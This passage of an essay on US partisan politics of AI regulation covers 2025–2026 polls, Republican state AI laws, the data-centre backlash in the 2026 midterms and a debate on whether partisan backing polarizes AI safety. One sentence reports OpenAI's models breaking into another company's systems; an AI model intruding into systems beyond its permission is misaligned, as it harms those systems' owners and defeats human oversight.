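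The clearest comparison comes from Navigator Research, which asked about regulation before and after the posts. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters from an online panel, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats wanted more regulation of AI (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025). In October 2026 the figures were 61% and 74% (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Progressive strategists advise Navigator, so it may well prefer questions that make regulation sound attractive, but that would affect both surveys.

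A change of two points among a few hundred Republicans could easily be chance. Republican support for regulation evidently survived Trump's posts, but the posts may have stopped it from rising as Democratic support did. Democratic support grew by 11 points during ten months in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and prominent researchers warned of extinction.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 3,526 registered voters in the six days to 5 October and found that 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. About a third of Republicans said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Among all voters, 62% thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same as in August 2025.

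*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the posts. Its results sheet names no sponsor. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were unsure. When asked whether they put safety or innovation first, 73% chose safety. The survey did not define safety, so some may have been thinking of child safety or scams.

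Other polls suggest that Republicans take the danger less seriously than Democrats. A week after the posts, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). It is unclear how much of that gap Trump created, because there is no earlier answer to the same question to compare.

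The posts may have hurt his party. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll from just before the posts, in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. On 22 September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. Two pollsters can differ for many reasons, but Rasmussen's results usually favor Republicans, so its polling method probably doesn't explain the Democratic lead. One Republican donor quoted by The Daily Beast feared that AI "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year".

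### What Republican states have done

Republican states have passed AI laws of their own, mostly to protect children and consumers. In 2024 Governor Spencer Cox of Utah signed a law that requires businesses to tell customers, if asked, whether they are talking to an AI. A 2025 Utah law restricts what mental health chatbots may do with users' personal information.

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It was much closer to California's SB 53 than to an ordinary consumer law. The White House opposed it, so the tech right was fighting an AI safety bill that a conservative had written for a conservative state.

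Texas legislated directly on the subjects that divide the parties. In June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149, which bans building or using AI systems with intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal result alone does not prove that intent, whereas Colorado's law also covers unlawful impact.

Texas Republicans considered regulating the political leanings of AI models. An early version of the Texas bill would also have banned AI that intentionally discriminated against political viewpoints. The enacted law is much narrower. It forbids building AI with the sole aim of violating people's constitutional rights, so it would be hard to use against a chatbot whose answers merely lean left.

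In 2024, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that requires a disclaimer on certain political ads made with AI. The law does not let officials decide which opinions are false, though a critic could still call it a misinformation rule.

Abbott's reversal on data centres shows how quickly a Republican governor can respond to voters. In 2025 he said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He still lost his seat that November. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that his opponent called it a pause "in name only", and that a watchdog group had found the state was still issuing some permits.

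In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% opposed building one in their community. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican politician in a safe seat can therefore ignore his voters' views on data centres, and probably on AI safety too.

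### Whether support from one party would do harm

People who want AI rules disagree about whether to accept open support from Democrats and progressive groups. Many fear that AI safety will become partisan, as climate policy did. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee in 2008, campaigned on a plan to limit carbon emissions. Within a few years such a plan had become a liability in a Republican primary, and the parties' voters had moved far apart on climate change.

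Some effective altruists think that AI's promoters have allied themselves with the right, and that opposition will therefore come from the left whatever safety advocates do.

garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that partisan support does not make a popular issue less popular. He points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on his crackdown in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders criticised Flock, a company whose cameras track cars, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. garrison wants safety groups to work with partisans who have large audiences, and also to fund right-wing groups worried about AI.

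Navigator's figures partly support him, since Republican support for regulation was at least as high in October as it had been the previous December, even after Trump and Sanders had taken opposite sides. But the gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 13, and conservative Republicans' concern about AI in daily life had been falling since 2023. The parties also took years to divide on climate.

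One of his examples, Trump's retreat on tariffs, shows that an unpopular president can give way under pressure, but it doesn't show that Republican voters came to agree with Democrats. Such pressure may be enough to win Trump's signature in the next two years. But a lasting law needs Republicans who will defend it after he leaves office, and the climate comparison is more worrying for that goal.

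The outcome may depend on how much voters care. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% called AI one of their two most important issues. People can easily adopt their party's line on a subject they rarely think about. But in Navigator's polls, the share who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. As voters think more about AI, they may become harder for Trump to persuade, or they may pay more attention to which party is on which side.

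The midterms did not settle the dispute. Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Their defeats still leave AI safety with fewer Republican supporters in the new Congress.

garrison allows one possible exception to his argument that groups will take money from donors who also fund the other side. They might refuse it if the donor is as notorious a partisan as George Soros, the liberal financier. Dustin Moskovitz is nowhere near as famous as Soros, but Trump's allies spent September 2026 making the movement he funds much better known.
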